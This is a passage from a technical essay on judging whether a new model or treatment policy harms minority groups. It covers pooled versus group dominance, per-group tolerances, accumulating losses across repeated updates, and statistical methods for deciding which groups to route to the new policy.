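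Limited budgets have the same effect as shared parameters. Suppose a developer can run a slow, careful mode on only 100 of every 1,000 prompts, and it raises the chance of success by 0.4 on a majority prompt and 0.2 on a minority one. The reference divides these uses in proportion to group size, 90 and 10, for 38 extra successes. Giving all 100 to the majority yields 40, but the minority loses its two extra successes. A limit on average harm also works like a budget, which is why a single λ in the language model example let harm rise on the prompts where harmful answers were most helpful.

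Optimising a risk measure over the pooled distribution can conflict with doing best for each group, even when the groups share no parameters or budget. Leqi and Kennedy show this for a rule that maximises the pooled median. Suppose two groups are equally common and have normally distributed outcomes. In group 1, treatment raises the mean from 1 to 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 4. Group 2's standard deviation is always 1. If group 2's mean is 1, treating group 1 raises the pooled median from 1.0 to 1.2. If group 2's mean is 0, treating group 1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. Whether group 1 gets the treatment therefore depends on how well group 2 is doing, although treatment doubles group 1's own median in both cases. Leqi and Kennedy call this unfair across groups, and propose treating patients whenever the median for patients like them is higher with treatment.

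In a simulation in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), maximising the pooled 10th percentile raised it from −0.327 to 0.126 but lowered the mean. Part of the gain came from allowing a different treatment in one subgroup.

### Tolerances and named groups

A developer who cannot separate the groups may prefer a rule between pooled and group dominance. One such rule requires pooled dominance and also allows each group a small loss:

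F_new(t|g) ≤ F_ref(t|g) + ε for every group g and threshold t.

With ε = 0.02 and an indistinguishable minority, the developer can use the new policy on 10 percent of traffic, which raises the minority's chance of a useless answer from 0.30 to 0.32. The mean rises by 0.015. Out of 1,000 prompts, the majority gets 9 fewer useless answers and the minority gets 2 more. The gain grows in proportion to the tolerance. With ε = 0.10, the developer can use the new policy on half of the traffic, for a gain of 0.075, and with ε = 0.20 on all of it.

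Choosing the 10 percent at random is wasteful if the developer has any information about who would lose. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) makes the same criticism of random treatment. It limits the probability that a person does worse than they would have done untreated. Treating each person at random with a probability equal to that limit always meets it, but a better rule detects those whom the treatment would harm and leaves them out. With the imperfect language detector, the developer could send flagged prompts to the reference and use the new policy on half of the rest. The minority's loss would again be 0.02, but the mean would rise by about 0.083, more than five times as much as with random choice.

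The table gives the highest mean return each rule allows if the developer can only choose which of the two policies answers each prompt.

| | Groups indistinguishable | Imperfect detector | Groups known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled dominance | 1.150 | 1.165 | 1.180 |
| Pooled dominance, tolerance of 0.02 for each group | 1.015 | 1.083 | 1.180 |
| Group dominance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.180 |

The tolerance has to apply to each group. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that if the average size of a change over all users is at most δ, the change for a subgroup with share w can still be as large as δ/w. For a minority of 10 percent, an average of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.2, which is the minority's loss in the running example. So a limit of 0.02 on the average loss, with no offset for gains, would permit the new policy on all traffic, while the same limit for each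 group permits it on only a tenth of traffic. Limiting the average loss over the worst-off share of users, as the requirement on every subpopulation of a given size does, closes most of this gap. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) acknowledges that its harm budget for a whole population does not protect every subgroup.

Another compromise is to require dominance in a few named groups and pooled dominance among everyone else. This suits a developer with contracts or legal duties towards particular groups, and it takes much less data than testing every group. A group outside the list can lose any amount, provided that other unlisted groups gain enough at the same thresholds. In the variant with long and short prompts, naming the minority protects it, but the share of useless answers to the majority's long prompts still rises from 30 to 40 percent.

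If the pooled requirement covers only the unnamed users, their distribution cannot get worse, but if it covers everybody, a large gain for a named group can offset a loss among the rest, as happened to the majority in the example of sequential dominance. A developer can also combine the two compromises by allowing no tolerance for named groups and a small tolerance for the others.

### How tolerances add up

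Developers update their models repeatedly. If each update may raise the minority's chance of a useless answer by up to 0.02 over the previous model, ten updates can raise it from 0.30 to 0.50, an increase the rule would not allow in a single update.

Medical researchers call this *biocreep*. It occurs in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than the current one. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive drugs, each tested against the one before, that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original treatment. Poorly run trials make the problem worse. If 10 percent of participants end up on the other arm's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. A test of two language models has the same weakness if a fallback system sends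 some of the new model's prompts to the old one unnoticed. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the original drug's own placebo-controlled trials, not just on its result in a later comparison.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated different choices of the model against which updates to a diagnostic classifier are compared. An update passed if neither its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was more than 0.05 worse, and at least one was better. In one simulation the proposed models slowly deteriorated, each losing 0.025 on one measure and gaining 0.0125 on the other, with the measure that fell alternating. In a second, the proposals improved at first and then alternately worsened and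 improved. The table gives the final model's average sensitivity over 50 runs.

| Each update compared with | Deteriorating proposals | Improving, then fluctuating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The initial model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every previously approved model | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Comparing updates with the last approved model let small losses accumulate. Comparing them with the initial model prevented this, but once the classifier had improved, it allowed updates that lost much of that improvement. Comparing them with every approved model did well in both simulations. It was slower to accept good updates, partly because it also limited the expected number of bad approvals over time. When each proposal was a large improvement, its average sensitivity over the run was 0.753, against 0.771 for comparison with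 the last approved model.

*Safin-1.5*, a language model that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026, uses a mixture of these comparisons. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes repeated rounds of safety training in which an update has to pass a selection gate:

- The success rate of attacks must be lower than for the current model.
- Compliance with harmless requests must be no more than ε below the *initial* model's.
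- Instruction following must also be no more than ε below the initial model's.

Because the last two limits refer to the initial model, small losses within the tolerance cannot accumulate over rounds. Later rounds can still undo gains. If instruction following rose from 80 to 90 percent and ε were 2 points, a later update could lower it to 78. The gate's limits apply to overall scores, so a group could lose more than ε while the overall score stayed within the limit. To protect groups, a developer would have to apply the limits to each one separately.

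The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in December 2024 that makers of AI-enabled medical devices test each modified version against both the original device and the last modified version. The current version of that guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Applying this to a language model means keeping the original and running it again on current prompts, since its old scores come from an older mix of prompts.

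### Learning from data whom to route

Routing depends on the developer knowing which groups the new policy harms. In the running example, with ten minority responses from each policy, the new policy would look better for the minority about 12 percent of the time. A developer who trusted that data would then route the minority to the policy that harms it.

Choosing groups by their results also exaggerates the benefit of routing. Suppose a new policy and its reference both fail 30 percent of the time in each of 100 equally common groups, and the evaluator has 100 responses per policy in each group. The new policy will look better in about half of the groups. Using it only in those groups will seem to cut failures by about 2.6 percentage points overall, although the true gain is zero.

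Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of Treating the Optimal Subgroup*, study the gain from treating only the people who benefit. They recall an analysis of an aspirin trial in which a drug that clearly prevented heart attacks seemed to harm people born under two astrological signs. They show that standard confidence intervals can fail when the treatment has no effect for some people, because the estimated group of beneficiaries keeps changing however much data arrive. Their method goes through the data in order, estimating the group from the observations so far, measuring the benefit on the next ones, and giving less weight to noisier estimates. For the case where nobody benefits, they set a minimum on the estimated noise, but they only conjecture that the resulting interval is valid.

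A developer can limit the harm by requiring evidence of a gain before leaving the reference. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its rule picks N greater than 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the gain over the reference is positive. If the rule were applied to each group separately, a group would get the new policy only when its data show a gain. The rule's no-harm guarantee holds in large samples and covers the average return, not dominance.

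A rule can be more cautious and still deploy a new policy almost as often. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) compared rules for choosing a router that saves money by sending some requests to cheaper models. A rule with a fixed safety margin of 0.05 deployed a router in 87.7 percent of cases, and the deployed router failed its requirement in 6.1 percent of all cases. A rule called MARC-P deployed a router in 85.8 percent of cases, and the router failed in 0.6 percent of all cases.

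Setting aside part of the data is the simplest way to avoid using the same responses to choose a group and to test it, but it leaves less data for each task. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, propose a more economical method:

1. Start with the whole population as the candidate group.
2. Test whether the average gain in the group is positive, using part of an overall 5 percent error allowance. If it is, report the group and stop.
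3. Otherwise shrink the group by removing the people whom a model predicts to gain least. The model may learn only from people already outside the group.
4. Add the removed people's data to the model and repeat.

The data inside the group behave like a fresh random sample from it, because nobody has used them to choose its boundary. The tests also correct for earlier, larger groups not having passed. The chance of reporting a group whose average gain is not positive is therefore at most 5 percent. This limit is exact for yes-or-no outcomes and approximate, in large samples, for randomised experiments. In one simulated trial with 1,500 people, chiseling's best result was 38 percent better than data splitting's best, measured by the group's average gain times its size.

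The guarantee covers only the group's average. In the running example, the whole population gains 0.15 on average, so with enough data chiseling could stop at step 2 and report everyone, including the minority. A developer who wants to protect the minority should skip the early tests and keep shrinking the group until the model predicts a gain for everybody left. Cheng and colleagues allow any choice of when to test, and the data in the final group remain suitable for standard tests. The evaluator could then test dominance there at every threshold and require every test to pass, as in the section on groups. This would establish pooled dominance within the routed group, but that group could still contain a small group that loses.

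### When everyone draws from the same lottery

The best argument for pooled dominance is that users may all draw their prompts from the same lottery. Let P_i(x) be the share of user i's prompts that fall in context x. The return distribution that this user faces is

F_i(t) = Σ P_i(x) F(t|x).

If every user has the same mix of prompts, each F_i equals the pooled F, so pooled dominance is equivalent to dominance for each user. No user loses for another's gain, and everyone who prefers more reward to less, and values it equally on every prompt, would choose the new policy. Rejecting it because it fails group dominance would then deny these users an improvement they want.

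In the running example, this describes a service where everyone is bilingual and writes one prompt in ten in the less common language. The users' mixes can differ, because the break-even share is one third and the new policy is better for any user who writes less than that in the less common language.

The argument fails for users whose prompts all come from one group. Suppose a second service has the same total traffic, but a tenth of its users write only in the less common language and the others never do. That tenth never send the prompts on which the new policy does better, so the majority's gains cannot compensate them.

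Pooled dominance may not be enough even for bilingual users unless the language is drawn independently for each prompt. Suppose they work in one language for a whole session, and one session in ten is in the less common language. Under the reference, the chance that all five prompts in a session get useless answers is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. Under the new policy it is 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or 0.34 percent. The new policy dominates for a single prompt but not for the total return of a five-prompt session, so a user who mainly fears a wasted session could reasonably refuse it.

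A developer who can link prompts to users can group users by their mix of prompts to check which case applies, then test dominance within each group. In the bilingual service all users fall into one group, so the test is the same as pooled dominance, while in the second service it is the same as group dominance. Without that link, the two services' logs look identical, and the developer has no basis for assuming that users share a lottery.
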